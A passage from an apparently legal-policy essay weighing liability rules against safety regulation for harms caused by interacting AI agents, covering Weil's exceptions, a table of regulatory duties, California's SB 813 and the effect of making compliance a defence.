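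Both sides wrote mainly about the few companies that build the most advanced models. Weil's premise is harder to defend for thousands of small deployers. Many of them would have too little money for the threat of damages to matter much, and most cyber insurers still don't base premiums on each customer's precautions. He has a stronger case against detailed safety rules, because a regulator is unlikely to know which precautions would make agents run by unrelated parties safe when they interact.

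Ramakrishnan has since put more weight on regulation. In his 2026 article, he defends negligence as the main form of liability for developers, but calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" because it encourages secrecy. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do.

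### Weil's own exceptions

Weil lists risks that liability handles badly, including disasters without an earlier near miss and political misinformation. Most of the others also matter for interacting agents:

- Safety research benefits everyone, so companies do too little of it even if they are liable for harm. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies.
- Companies may move to countries with weaker liability. If a foreign deployer's agents harm Americans and it has no assets in the United States, an American judgment may be worthless. Treaties could make countries enforce each other's judgments, though Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.
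- Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and Weil expects officials to respond more to politics than to the prospect of damages. An army's purchasing agents could therefore disrupt a market without anyone paying for the harm.
- A company may be unable to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing its model, however much it would owe for the harm they did with it. Weil accepts that some security rules, with direct help from the government, may be justified here.

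He also thinks the government may need to regulate the release of open-weight models directly. So even the strongest advocate of liability wants regulation in several areas, though he treats it as a way to fill gaps.

### Sorting duties by the prediction they need

Regulatory duties differ greatly in how much a regulator must know beforehand. The table orders some of them roughly from least to most.

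| Duty | What the regulator must predict | Does liability depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify each agent and its deployer | Almost nothing | Yes, to find the defendants |
| Log hand-overs between agents | Which records a court will need | Yes, to prove who contributed |
| Report incidents | Which kinds of event matter | Yes, when victims can't see what harmed them |
| Prove insurance | Roughly how large the harm could be | Yes, when deployers have few assets |
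| Have an outsider check that the firm follows its own safety plan | Little, because the firm writes the plan | No |
| Fit a shut-off or spending cap | Roughly how much damage an agent could do | No |
| Meet a design standard | Which designs will be dangerous, including in combination | No |
| Obtain approval before release | How the system will behave among other systems, some of which don't exist yet | No |

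The proposal depends on the first four duties. Without them, the neighbour in the chlorine leak might not be able to identify X, prove its part in the leak or collect any money. A government that adopted strict liability without these duties would mostly be promising victims compensation that courts couldn't deliver. Liability also gives deployers a reason to hide incidents, so the penalty for hiding one has to apply even if nobody sues.

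Some laws already impose duties of this kind, though mostly on developers. Under California's SB 53, large developers of advanced models must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent danger, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write a safety plan and hire outside auditors every year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes this bill and a draft federal law that would require outside checks twice a year. The Illinois auditors would mainly check compliance, so a developer might pass by faithfully following a weak plan. Under the federal draft, auditors would also judge whether the plan was adequate, which takes more prediction.

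Approval before release would require much more. The committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants the government to treat advanced AI models like airplanes. Independent experts would test each model for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block or reverse its release. Such tests might catch a model that is dangerous by itself, but they would be much less useful for predicting what it will do among other firms' agents. Even teams of agents that all run on the same model have behaved very differently from agents working alone.

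Ramakrishnan suggests a way to require precautions without asking a regulator to choose them. A developer that caused a catastrophe could owe extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable, if it had not used a precaution that a comparable developer was using and that might plausibly have prevented the harm. The industry would then set the standard as it learned. But a developer that invented a new precaution would expose competitors that didn't use it to extra liability, so competitors might press one another not to innovate. The rule also does nothing if the whole industry has missed the danger.

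Duties to register agents and keep logs need little prediction, but they still cost money. Like compulsory insurance, they would reduce liability's advantage in administrative cost. It would make sense to exempt agents that can do very little harm, such as those that only read prices.

### Should compliance protect a defendant?

US courts usually treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. Following the rule is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. Voluntary standards can also count as evidence, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that those for AI already have legal force because courts ask what practice was reasonable. Under strict liability, compliance would make no difference unless a statute provided otherwise.

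California considered several answers in SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill originally removed all liability, except for intentional misconduct, for injuries or property damage caused by a certified AI system. A private organisation chosen by the attorney general would have certified the systems. The committee gave the example of a company that noticed serious faults in a certified self-driving system, put the cars on the road anyway and killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

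The committee also warned that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself. Fathom argues against relying on negligence lawsuits because judges and juries without expertise decide what care was reasonable, and only after people have been hurt. Strict liability would largely remove that problem.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise. Governor Newsom signed the final law, which omits that presumption, on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. The law doesn't require audits, and failing to meet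 a standard doesn't by itself create liability. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405 that day, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has until 2028 to decide who qualifies as an approved verifier. The act leaves defendants in roughly the same position as under ordinary negligence law. Its clause on audits isn't limited to negligence, though, so if California made deployers strictly liable, a court would have to decide what an audit was relevant to. An audit might bear on whether the system caused the harm, but showing that the deployer was careful shouldn't excuse it from liability.

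Much depends on this choice, as Shavell's numbers illustrate. Suppose firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, and the required standard is $70. Suppose also that a presumption of care halves the chance that a firm has to pay, though this is only a guess at its effect.

| Effect of meeting the $70 standard | Care by a firm that could do $100,000 of harm | Its expected harm | Average cost per firm |
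|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $88.82 | $14 | $94.73 |
| Presumption of care | $81.89 | $28 | $98.77 |
| Complete defence | $70 | $91 | $120.15 |

A complete defence gives the most dangerous firms no reason to spend more than $70, which makes the low standard very harmful. Raising the standard to $86.12 would bring the average back to $96.12, but the regulator would then have to predict much more. A legislature can adopt a low standard or a complete defence, but shouldn't combine them. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that protecting firms that comply could keep AI safety practice from developing beyond an early stage.

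Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that making compliance a complete defence can still be best when the regulator never mistakes a dangerous firm for a safe one, or when the activity is so valuable that even dangerous firms do more good than harm without precautions. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages but not eliminate them. They think a complete defence may suit vaccines but not airplanes.

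Agents that can move money or chemicals seem closer to airplanes. A certifier that tests one agent at a time will also sometimes approve agents that are dangerous together. All three agents in the chlorine leak might have passed such a test, and the neighbour could then have recovered nothing from any of the companies under the original SB 813.

For deployers, then, the case for a complete defence is weak. A presumption of care makes sense only under negligence, since a strictly liable firm must pay even if it was careful. Deployers could still benefit from certification without special protection in court, because an insurer can charge less to cover certified agents if they cause fewer accidents. The insurer will lose money if it trusts a bad certificate.
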